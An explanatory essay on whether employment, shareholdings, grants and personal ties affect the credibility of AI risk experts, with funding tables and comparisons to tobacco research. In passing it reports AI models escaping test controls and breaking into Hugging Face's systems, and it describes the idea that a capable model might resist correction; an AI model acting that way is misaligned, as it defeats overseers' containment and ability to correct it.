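# Industry and philanthropic ties and the credibility of AI risk experts

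## What AI risk experts claim and why their ties are questioned

AI risk experts are people whose research or professional work concerns severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and who advise the public or governments about it. Many work for frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Others work at nonprofits and universities that depend on a few philanthropic donors, some of whom hold shares in those companies. In 2026, an open dispute broke out over whether these ties should lower the public's trust in the experts.

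On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people want), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for the whole industry to slow down. Two months later, the company raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes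 Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Critics argue that AI companies benefit from warnings about AI risk. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, wrote that tales of rogue machines impress investors. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get rules that suit it. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. The communications scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the danger may be real but argues that the warnings work as advertising, "intentional or not". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he writes but finds that every one of his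 proposals would benefit Anthropic.

Coxon told an interviewer that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price (Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). The blogger Scott Alexander rejects explanations based on motive altogether, chiefly because researchers with no company ties are just as worried (Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). The debate combines two disputes, one over whether the warnings are true and another over whether the people who give them deserve belief. Settling one does not settle the other. Karpf, for example, accepts that these people are sincere but does not trust them.

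### What the experts assert

One claim is that people who want to break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous virus, but lack the skill, could get it from a capable AI model. Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the main cases of such misuse.

Loss of control is harder to picture. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with aims that they did not intend and cannot easily detect. A wrong aim is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable system might resist correction because correction would keep it from reaching that aim. AI also now does part of the work of building the next AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears that this loop could produce systems faster than anyone can learn to understand or restrain them. The most extreme outcome is extinction, if systems that no one can stop pursue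 goals incompatible with human survival. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate of the probability of that outcome, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

AI risk experts cite recent incidents as evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Amodei reads the episode as a warning that, within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Many security specialists saw the break-in as a more familiar kind of problem. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents so far as security incidents and suggests that better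 security practice is the more attainable place to start. Anthropic has changed its explanation of similar incidents. In July it attributed three break-ins by its Claude models mostly to faulty test set-ups, but in September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

Outsiders have little means of choosing between these readings. The most capable models are closed to nearly everyone but their developers, the companies hold the full records of such tests, and the gravest forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet. Companies may also vet the research they release. A former OpenAI employee, interviewed by Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff combed research papers for unflattering implications. Most people, including legislators, therefore have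 to rely on what others tell them.

### Authority, conflict and independence

A person or group has epistemic authority when their standing gives others reason to believe them on a subject those others cannot check themselves. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, belief and justification, according to the Reuters Institute's (2026) glossary for journalists.) Standing does not always match knowledge. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes someone who really knows many truths in a field and can answer new questions in it from a "reputational expert", whom people merely believe to have that knowledge and ability.

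Groups can hold such authority too. The usual definition of an "epistemic community" comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who in 1992 described it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain who share principles, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy aim. Haas was interested in how such networks come to steer governments when the subject is technical and politicians are unsure. Under his definition, a community can be influential and mistaken.

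A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or friendship, will unduly influence professional judgement. Because the definition concerns a person's situation, a researcher who has never slanted a result can still have a serious conflict. Independence is freedom from anyone who stands to gain or lose from the expert's conclusion.

Whether experts have a financial stake doesn't settle who is right. In the late 1980s, Robert Gallo, an American virologist who drew royalties from an HIV blood test, argued that the virus causes AIDS. Peter Duesberg, an eminent molecular biologist at Berkeley with no comparable stake, claimed that HIV was harmless. Anyone who judged them by their financial interests alone would have sided with Duesberg, who was wrong. Experts without financial ties can also be biased. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion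 and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A biologist attached to a theory, or an AI researcher attached to a forecast, can read too much into the data even without a sponsor.

### How a lay person can choose between experts

Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions of his own in the field to judge them by. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still learn whether a witness was at the scene and had good eyesight. Goldman proposes five sources of similarly indirect evidence for judging experts.

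The novice can listen to the two experts' arguments. He can't check the technical premises, but he can notice whether one expert answers objections that the other leaves unanswered, though Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor guides. He can find out how many other experts agree with each side, and use degrees and professional honours to see how people qualified to judge expertise rate the two. He can also look for interests and biases. Finally, he can examine track records, since anyone can check some specialist predictions afterwards, such as whether an eclipse took place when predicted.

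Of these, agreement is the easiest to misjudge. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, since 0.8/0.4 is 2. Ten such endorsements, reached independently, multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or roughly a thousand. If nine of the ten experts repeat whatever the tenth believes, the ten endorsements together only double the odds, because the nine would repeat the tenth's errors as readily as her correct judgments. An additional expert who is not fully independent still gives a novice some further evidence, as long as she is more likely to agree with a colleague who is right than with one who is wrong.

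In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson argues that citizens in a democracy must be able to accept policies based on science they cannot follow. She proposes that they judge experts on expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, then look for a consensus among those who pass. Citizens rank expertise from lay people, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers whose peers recognise them as leaders. Conflicts of interest, faked or plagiarised work, and a habit of misrepresenting opponents count against an expert's honesty. Epistemic responsibility means being answerable to other inquirers, and experts fail at it when they evade peer review or keep repeating a claim without addressing published refutations. Anderson tested this method on global warming and found it easy for anyone with an ordinary education and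 web access.

Interests are one of several entries on both lists. A conflict of interest reduces the weight of a person's testimony but doesn't rule it out. Anderson treats such conflicts as a matter of honesty, which fits a hired denier better than a sincere researcher who owns shares. Goldman is more useful for the sincere researcher, because he observes that interests can bias the opinions of people who have no intention of lying. He also points out that a bias shared across a whole field does more damage than one person's, because it undermines the other evidence too. The colleagues who agree with the expert and the senior figures who vouch for the expert are then under the same influence.

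Nearly all of these tests are hard to apply to AI risk. Anderson's example, climate science, is a settled discipline with academies and a large reviewed literature, whereas people still dispute who counts as an expert on machines that might escape control. Leading researchers also disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give warnings, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with them, does not. LeCun runs an AI company, as Alexander points out, so a commercial stake does not distinguish worried experts from unworried ones. Track records help only with nearer-term claims. By late 2027 it will be possible to partly check Amodei's forecast about what agents could do to the internet, but no one will ever be able to usefully check a forecast of extinction.

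*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman and his successors, denies that lay people can reliably use Goldman's list to reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict. That seems right about deciding which expert is correct. A minister who works through the list will not learn whether AI will escape human control. But she may learn that ten signatories represent only three independent opinions, or that an adviser holds stock, and either discovery should change how much she relies on the advice.

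### The community and its patrons

Many people who sign statements on AI risk form their views in each other's company, so ten signatures may represent fewer than ten independent opinions. The AI safety community is the network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams working to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that the term, read plainly, would cover any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, but people in the field tend to reserve it for work on catastrophic risks. Researchers who study present harms such as discrimination usually call their subject AI ethics, and the two camps often treat each other as rivals.

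In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of the AI safety community's "epistemic culture", the habits by which a group produces what it counts as knowledge. They trace the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and to the study of existential risk. They follow those ideas through four places: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their typical recruit is a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, starts using the forums, and eventually takes a job at a company that builds language models, where they still read the forums for research. People who followed this path now work in companies, universities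 and government. Ahmed and her colleagues call them an epistemic community because they share values and methods, a looser standard than Haas's, which also requires recognised expertise.

Their study describes how beliefs spread and does not show that the beliefs are false. Every science trains new researchers in shared assumptions, but this field has unusually few outsiders to challenge them. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is one of the field's largest donors, describes researchers who post results to preprint servers and the forum LessWrong more readily than to journals. It reports that they live mostly around London and San Francisco, and that many have close friends or partners who work at the frontier developers or in neighboring offices. Its writer found that most of these dealings were in good faith but still created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

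The field's money also came from a few sources. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and for more than a decade it and a few academics did almost all the work on AI risk. Stuart Russell opened a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. By then Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had begun the grants that made it the field's main funder. It gives away mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz was among the first investors. A second major funder appeared in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX endowed a Future Fund and also bought a large stake in Anthropic. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work bearing on its assumptions about the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt that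 November, which left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. In Beckstead's update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, a former member of the fund's staff told entrants that the prizes would very probably go unpaid and suggested that they send their work to Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

Anyone judging an AI risk expert's credibility, or setting up an expert body that others will trust, does best to start by finding out who pays the experts, what shares they hold, and who would lose a job or a friend by reaching a different conclusion. A list of ties is of little use without some knowledge of how similar ties have affected research in other fields, including research by honest people. Together, these make it possible to check each of the critics' charges against the record rather than accept or reject them all at once. The choice of safeguard comes last because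 different safeguards fix different problems. For example, a rule that experts must declare their shareholdings will reveal one adviser's stake in Anthropic but won't help when the same donor pays every member of a panel.

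## Who employs and funds AI risk experts

An expert's ties are easiest to map one kind at a time, because the evidence for each kind is different. Employers list their staff, and many foundations publish their grants. Shareholdings in a private company usually stay hidden until the company files to go public, as Anthropic did in October 2026. A friendship or marriage may become known only when one of the people involved mentions it. For each tie, it helps to note who provides the benefit, how much it is worth, and what the expert could say or do to jeopardize it. For example, a professor with one old grant and an engineer with unvested stock both have "industry ties", but only the engineer stands to lose much by angering the company.

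### Salaries

Most full-time AI safety researchers appear to work outside the frontier developers. The most detailed recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists 67 active organisations with about 604 technical staff. Anthropic employs 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90, or 15 per cent. The largest employer on the list is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has 31. About 500 more people work on policy, governance and advocacy, only 20 of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

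The company figures are probably too low. The count is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and it leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Parmy Olson separately made a rough estimate that the people at these companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A long-haul airliner seats about 300. If the companies employ that many and the outside figures are right, the companies' share rises from 15 to 37 per cent, still a minority.

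Company employees who warn about AI far outnumber company safety staff. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Most signatories must work on something other than safety, since they outnumber even the higher estimate of safety staff by almost four to one. Their salaries give them a conflict of interest, but its direction is unclear, because a slower industry might earn their employers less or might protect those employers from faster rivals.

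### Shares and promises to give them away

Shares give their owner a more direct interest in a company's success than a fixed salary does, because their value depends on how the company performs. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, according to the company filing reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. All seven have pledged 80 per cent of their holdings to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the holdings at $99.3 billion and the pledges at $79.4 billion, using the share price from the last private funding round. The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the money will be given or to whom.

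These pledges weaken the founders' financial interest without removing it. At the same price, a founder who kept the promise in full would still have about $2.8 billion. The charitable part also grows with the share price, so a founder who wants to fund good causes has a reason to want the company to do well.

The founders also don't have to give up control when they give away shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the founders set up, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Sataua explains that a founder keeps a say in how that share votes by retaining 2 per cent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the public offering. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Even so, a founder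 could give away nearly everything and remain one of the most powerful people in the industry, and a declaration of shareholdings would not show this. Exhibits to the filing show that Dario Amodei also votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Ordinary employees also hold stock, and in early 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of it. Many of them plan to give away some of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names three people at the company, including Dario Amodei, who have publicly promised at least 10 per cent of their income to charities they consider effective. It estimates that dozens or even hundreds of their colleagues have done the same.

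Some of this money may go to organisations that check Anthropic's work. The company's revised safety policy, published in February 2026, recommends that developers commission outside bodies to review their safety claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do such reviews. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic stock could still depend on donors who own a great deal of it. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts it from large developers. Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on donations from frontier developers' staff.

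### Grants

Many researchers outside the companies depend on grants, mostly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its largest funder is Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. Its spending on technical AI safety research more than tripled, reaching $157 million in 2025 compared with $46 million the year before, and paid for over 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It also funds work on AI policy and programmes that bring new people into the field.

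Rough public estimates as of August 2026 allow a comparison of Coefficient with the other funders of AI safety. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Known link to a frontier developer's shares |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Depends on the donors it advises |
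| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Its funder, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Invested in Anthropic under an earlier name |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no estimate | None established |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | None established |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate | None established |
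| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its donors |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | None established |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** | |

Coefficient gave 72 per cent of the 2025 total. A researcher it turned down that year could seek money only from the other funders, which together gave $154 million.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each participant's share. A single funder with all the money would score 1, and ten equal funders would score 0.1. For 2025 the sum is

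0.722² + 0.108² + 0.063² + 0.054² + four much smaller terms ≈ 0.54.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score. For the eight funders active in 2025, that number is about 1.85. In the estimates for 2026, the index falls to 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal-sized funders, mainly because Longview is growing quickly and the OpenAI Foundation has started to give.

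However, the 2026 figure for Coefficient looks too high. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. By September the organisation was on course to give away $2 billion in total, but about half of that was for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If all of the other half went to AI safety, nothing would remain for farm animals, pandemics or housing. If Coefficient's AI giving instead stays at $400 million, the index drops to 0.26, or 3.9 equal funders. The field is probably becoming less concentrated, but nobody can say by how much until the grants are public.

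Other weaknesses affect both years. Some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. Coefficient does not publish every grant, and several of the smaller figures are guesses. The 2026 estimate for Longview is double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year. The index also treats every name as an independent decision-maker, although Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and gives to Lightcone Commons.

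Acknowledgements in research papers give partial evidence of who funds the field. Of the roughly 2,300 AI safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and only 10 acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder. But about 1,700 have no detectable link to any of the field's specialised organisations or funders. Coefficient dominates philanthropic funding within a close-knit community, but a good deal of relevant research now happens outside it.

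Governments also pay for safety work, which the table leaves out. Bengio announced in October 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design (*Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, 2026). Depending on how many years the money has to last, LawZero's annual budget could be comparable to what the larger private funders give.

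### Which funders have invested in the companies

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in 2021. The company's announcement named Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. It also listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, who is a former Google chief executive, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. Funders backed by one of these investors supplied $475 million of the $554 million in the table for 2025, or 86 per cent. This percentage is based on who invested in that round. Some may have sold their stakes since, and a funder's other donors may have no stake.

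Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from a public sale, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the stake was worth about $500 million around that time. By November 2026 it was worth billions. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also funds AI safety groups or who votes the shares.

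The transfer addresses the suspicion that the couple favour Anthropic to get richer. But Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns from the investment back into philanthropy, and if he keeps that promise, his charitable budget will still depend partly on how Anthropic performs.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct link, since its wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its programme on making society more resilient to AI. Coefficient has older connections with OpenAI, which Politico described in 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the following year. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the grant supported safety work and bought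 no shares. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff, sat on Anthropic's four-person board in 2023, though the spokesman said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

### Marriages, careers and access

Few people have as many kinds of tie as Karnofsky. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, served as its chief executive and later directed its AI strategy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to share a home with her brother Dario, who also leads the company. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to help shape its safety strategy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. He therefore has financial ties to the company through both his salary and his wife's shares.

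Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote that he had a significant conflict of interest that was not going away, and that readers would have to decide how to weigh it. His wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He added that selling them would make little difference, since nobody married to the president of an AI company could claim to be impartial. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his. Readers know about the conflict because he disclosed it, but they cannot tell from this how his judgement would differ without it.

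Family ties also link some funders to their grantees. Berger writes in his annual letter that his wife joined the staff of MATS in December 2025. MATS trains people for careers in AI safety, and Coefficient has funded it since 2019, when it was a student side project. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in the field, some of them at the largest AI companies. Philanthropic money therefore pays to train people whom these companies later employ. The companies can also pay more than other employers can. Some candidates for jobs at Coefficient could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company.

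Researchers may hesitate to criticize a company that could later offer them a well-paid job, and lists of their current funding don't show this. Some researchers leave AI companies for outside organizations. In September 2026, a member of Anthropic's safety team announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he had left and would join METR. He wrote that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. It is worth asking whether people who make such a move kept shares in their old employer, since those shares would give them a continuing financial interest in it.

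Shared workspaces create weaker ties that are harder to document. Constellation in Berkeley and a similar centre in London house people from several safety organisations. Researchers there may have lunch with the people whose work they are supposed to criticise, though they could leave without losing money.

Companies can also offer access to unreleased models or internal records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and two METR researchers investigate on its premises for six days, TNW reported. The investigation required the company's permission, and an evaluator who expects to need permission again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even without taking its money. Redwood also depends on Coefficient, which granted it $36.6 million in November 2025.

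### Sponsored posts in government

Donors can pay for experts who work inside government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. By the time Politico reported on it in 2023, Horizon was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. These arrangements are legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

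Accounts differ on how much the funder influenced the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme did not select people for their belief in long-term AI risks or send them to particular offices. In an August 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Several of the offices replied that senior staff supervised the fellows. One senator's spokesperson said the senator's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. A fellow's presence in an office is therefore good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence over a bill.

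The institution that pays an expert is sometimes not the source of the money. Benjamin Buchanan took leave from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to advise the Biden White House on AI. Georgetown kept paying him, but the government reimbursed it each month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. His connection to a donor came through his earlier job at CSET. Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and supplied almost all its funds.

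Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that sponsored AI staff might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper itself points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's support for the chip restrictions is weak evidence that anyone adopted them on its behalf, especially when many people without shares in AI companies wanted them for national security reasons.

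Jason Matheny, who hired Buchanan, is an example of one person with several ties. He was CSET's founding director and later became chief executive of RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, to be spent at his discretion. In September of that year he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts, that he had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that its rules kept funders from influencing its findings.

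### Why the money for scrutiny follows share prices

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. Donors who give away a fixed fraction of their wealth each year give less when that wealth shrinks. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, annual giving would be $37 billion. If the companies' shares lost half their value, it would fall to $18.5 billion. Only part of either sum would go to AI safety, but safety groups that had hired staff expecting the larger sum would struggle to pay them.

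Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and by October Sataua's figure was more than twice that. Anthropic's public offering in November gave its shares a market price that changes every trading day. It also made it easier for donors to sell their shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, and doing so would protect their grantees from a fall in AI stocks.

TNW's argument goes too far, though, as a description of how the field has been funded until now. Most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI, so this money is not entirely separate from the industry, but it depended little on Anthropic's valuation. The dependence that TNW describes will grow as newly rich AI employees start to give.

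TNW also warns that a crash would shrink the budget for auditing AI just when the case for audits was strongest. That would be true if AI companies lost value after a serious accident, but if they lost value because customers found their products disappointing, there might be less to audit.

Donors' shareholdings could also affect which positions the experts take. An evaluator who reports a flaw in one model is unlikely to move the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A successful campaign to halt frontier AI training would destroy much of the wealth of any supporters who hold AI stock. Money from AI shareholders is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for advocates of drastic restrictions than for people who test models. This could shift the mix of views in the field even if no one changes their mind.

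### The funders' own account

Coefficient's leaders say that philanthropy took on this work because nobody else was ready to. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger argued that governments act slowly, that their AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He also rejected the description of his organisation as an "Anthropic Foundation". In 2023, Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it was misguided to think that its funders or grantees were motivated by financial gain. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so a wish to raise the value of Anthropic shares cannot explain why it started.

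Coefficient accepts that its dominance is a problem. In its October 2025 post "AI safety and security need more funders", it acknowledged that it held a concentrated share of the field's philanthropic money and invited others to correct its "blind spots". It has had some success in attracting other donors, and money from sources other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes. But many of the people now rich enough to join it own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. If they become funders, the Herfindahl index will fall and the field will look more diverse, while a larger share of its money will come from stakes in the companies it is supposed to watch.

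Moskovitz has become openly critical of Anthropic, which he helped to start. On 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, the New York Times published a statement in which he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He added that "A.I. is moving too fast" and called on Anthropic and every other frontier developer to slow down.

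## How money can bias a field whose researchers are honest

A funder can change what a field concludes by choosing which honest researchers to pay, even when both sides have good motives. Donors such as Moskovitz and Tuna may sincerely want AI to be safe, and there is little reason to think that the researchers they support write things they don't believe. Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer than AI researchers have, so the best numbers come from research on tobacco and drugs. They use the term "funding effect" for the statistical tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor.

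### Routes from funding to conclusions

Money can bias research through misconduct, as when a researcher invents data or a sponsor presses an author to rewrite a finding. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines how the conclusions of a review funded by the tobacco industry changed. Academic authors' final approval of their text, which defenders of such funding cite as a safeguard, does not prevent bias that arises without anyone breaking a rule.

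A funder can influence which questions researchers ask. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction" and argues that technology companies do something similar when they support research on how users spread misinformation rather than how the platforms are built.

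The choice of method can also bias results. Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* gives the example of a drug trial that administers the competitor's drug at a poor dose. Researchers can also choose how strict a statistical threshold to use. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, while collaborations between Meta and academics on possible harms to the 2020 US election used much stricter corrections. One of those collaborations found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after correction, so the result did not count as significant, though it would have under the threshold used for well-being. Both standards are defensible, and the bias comes from using the strict one for harms and the lenient one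 for benefits.

Researchers and sponsors also decide which results to publish. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, point out that contracts limiting what academic authors may publish are common in industry-funded trials. Grants affect careers too, since they pay for the students and papers that win people jobs, promotions and seats on editorial boards.

Self-censorship is the hardest route to document because it leaves no written record. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, gets about a third of its money from industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) observe that the institute has been largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause, but concede that the funders may not be the reason. A company that controls the data has less need for researchers to stay quiet, because it can decide what outsiders can study.

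### How large the funding effect is

In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated each article's quality without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking is harmless, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of them. Industry affiliation predicted an article's conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, 95 per cent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5), while quality, peer review, topic and year of publication did not.

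*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, in the BMJ, says that reviewers affiliated with the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to find no harm from passive smoking, but this confuses odds with probability. Of the affiliated authors' reviews, 94 per cent (29 of 31) found no harm, compared with 13 per cent (10 of 75) of the others, so affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The difference is still enormous, but it doesn't show whether the money changed the authors' minds or the industry sought out authors who already agreed with it.

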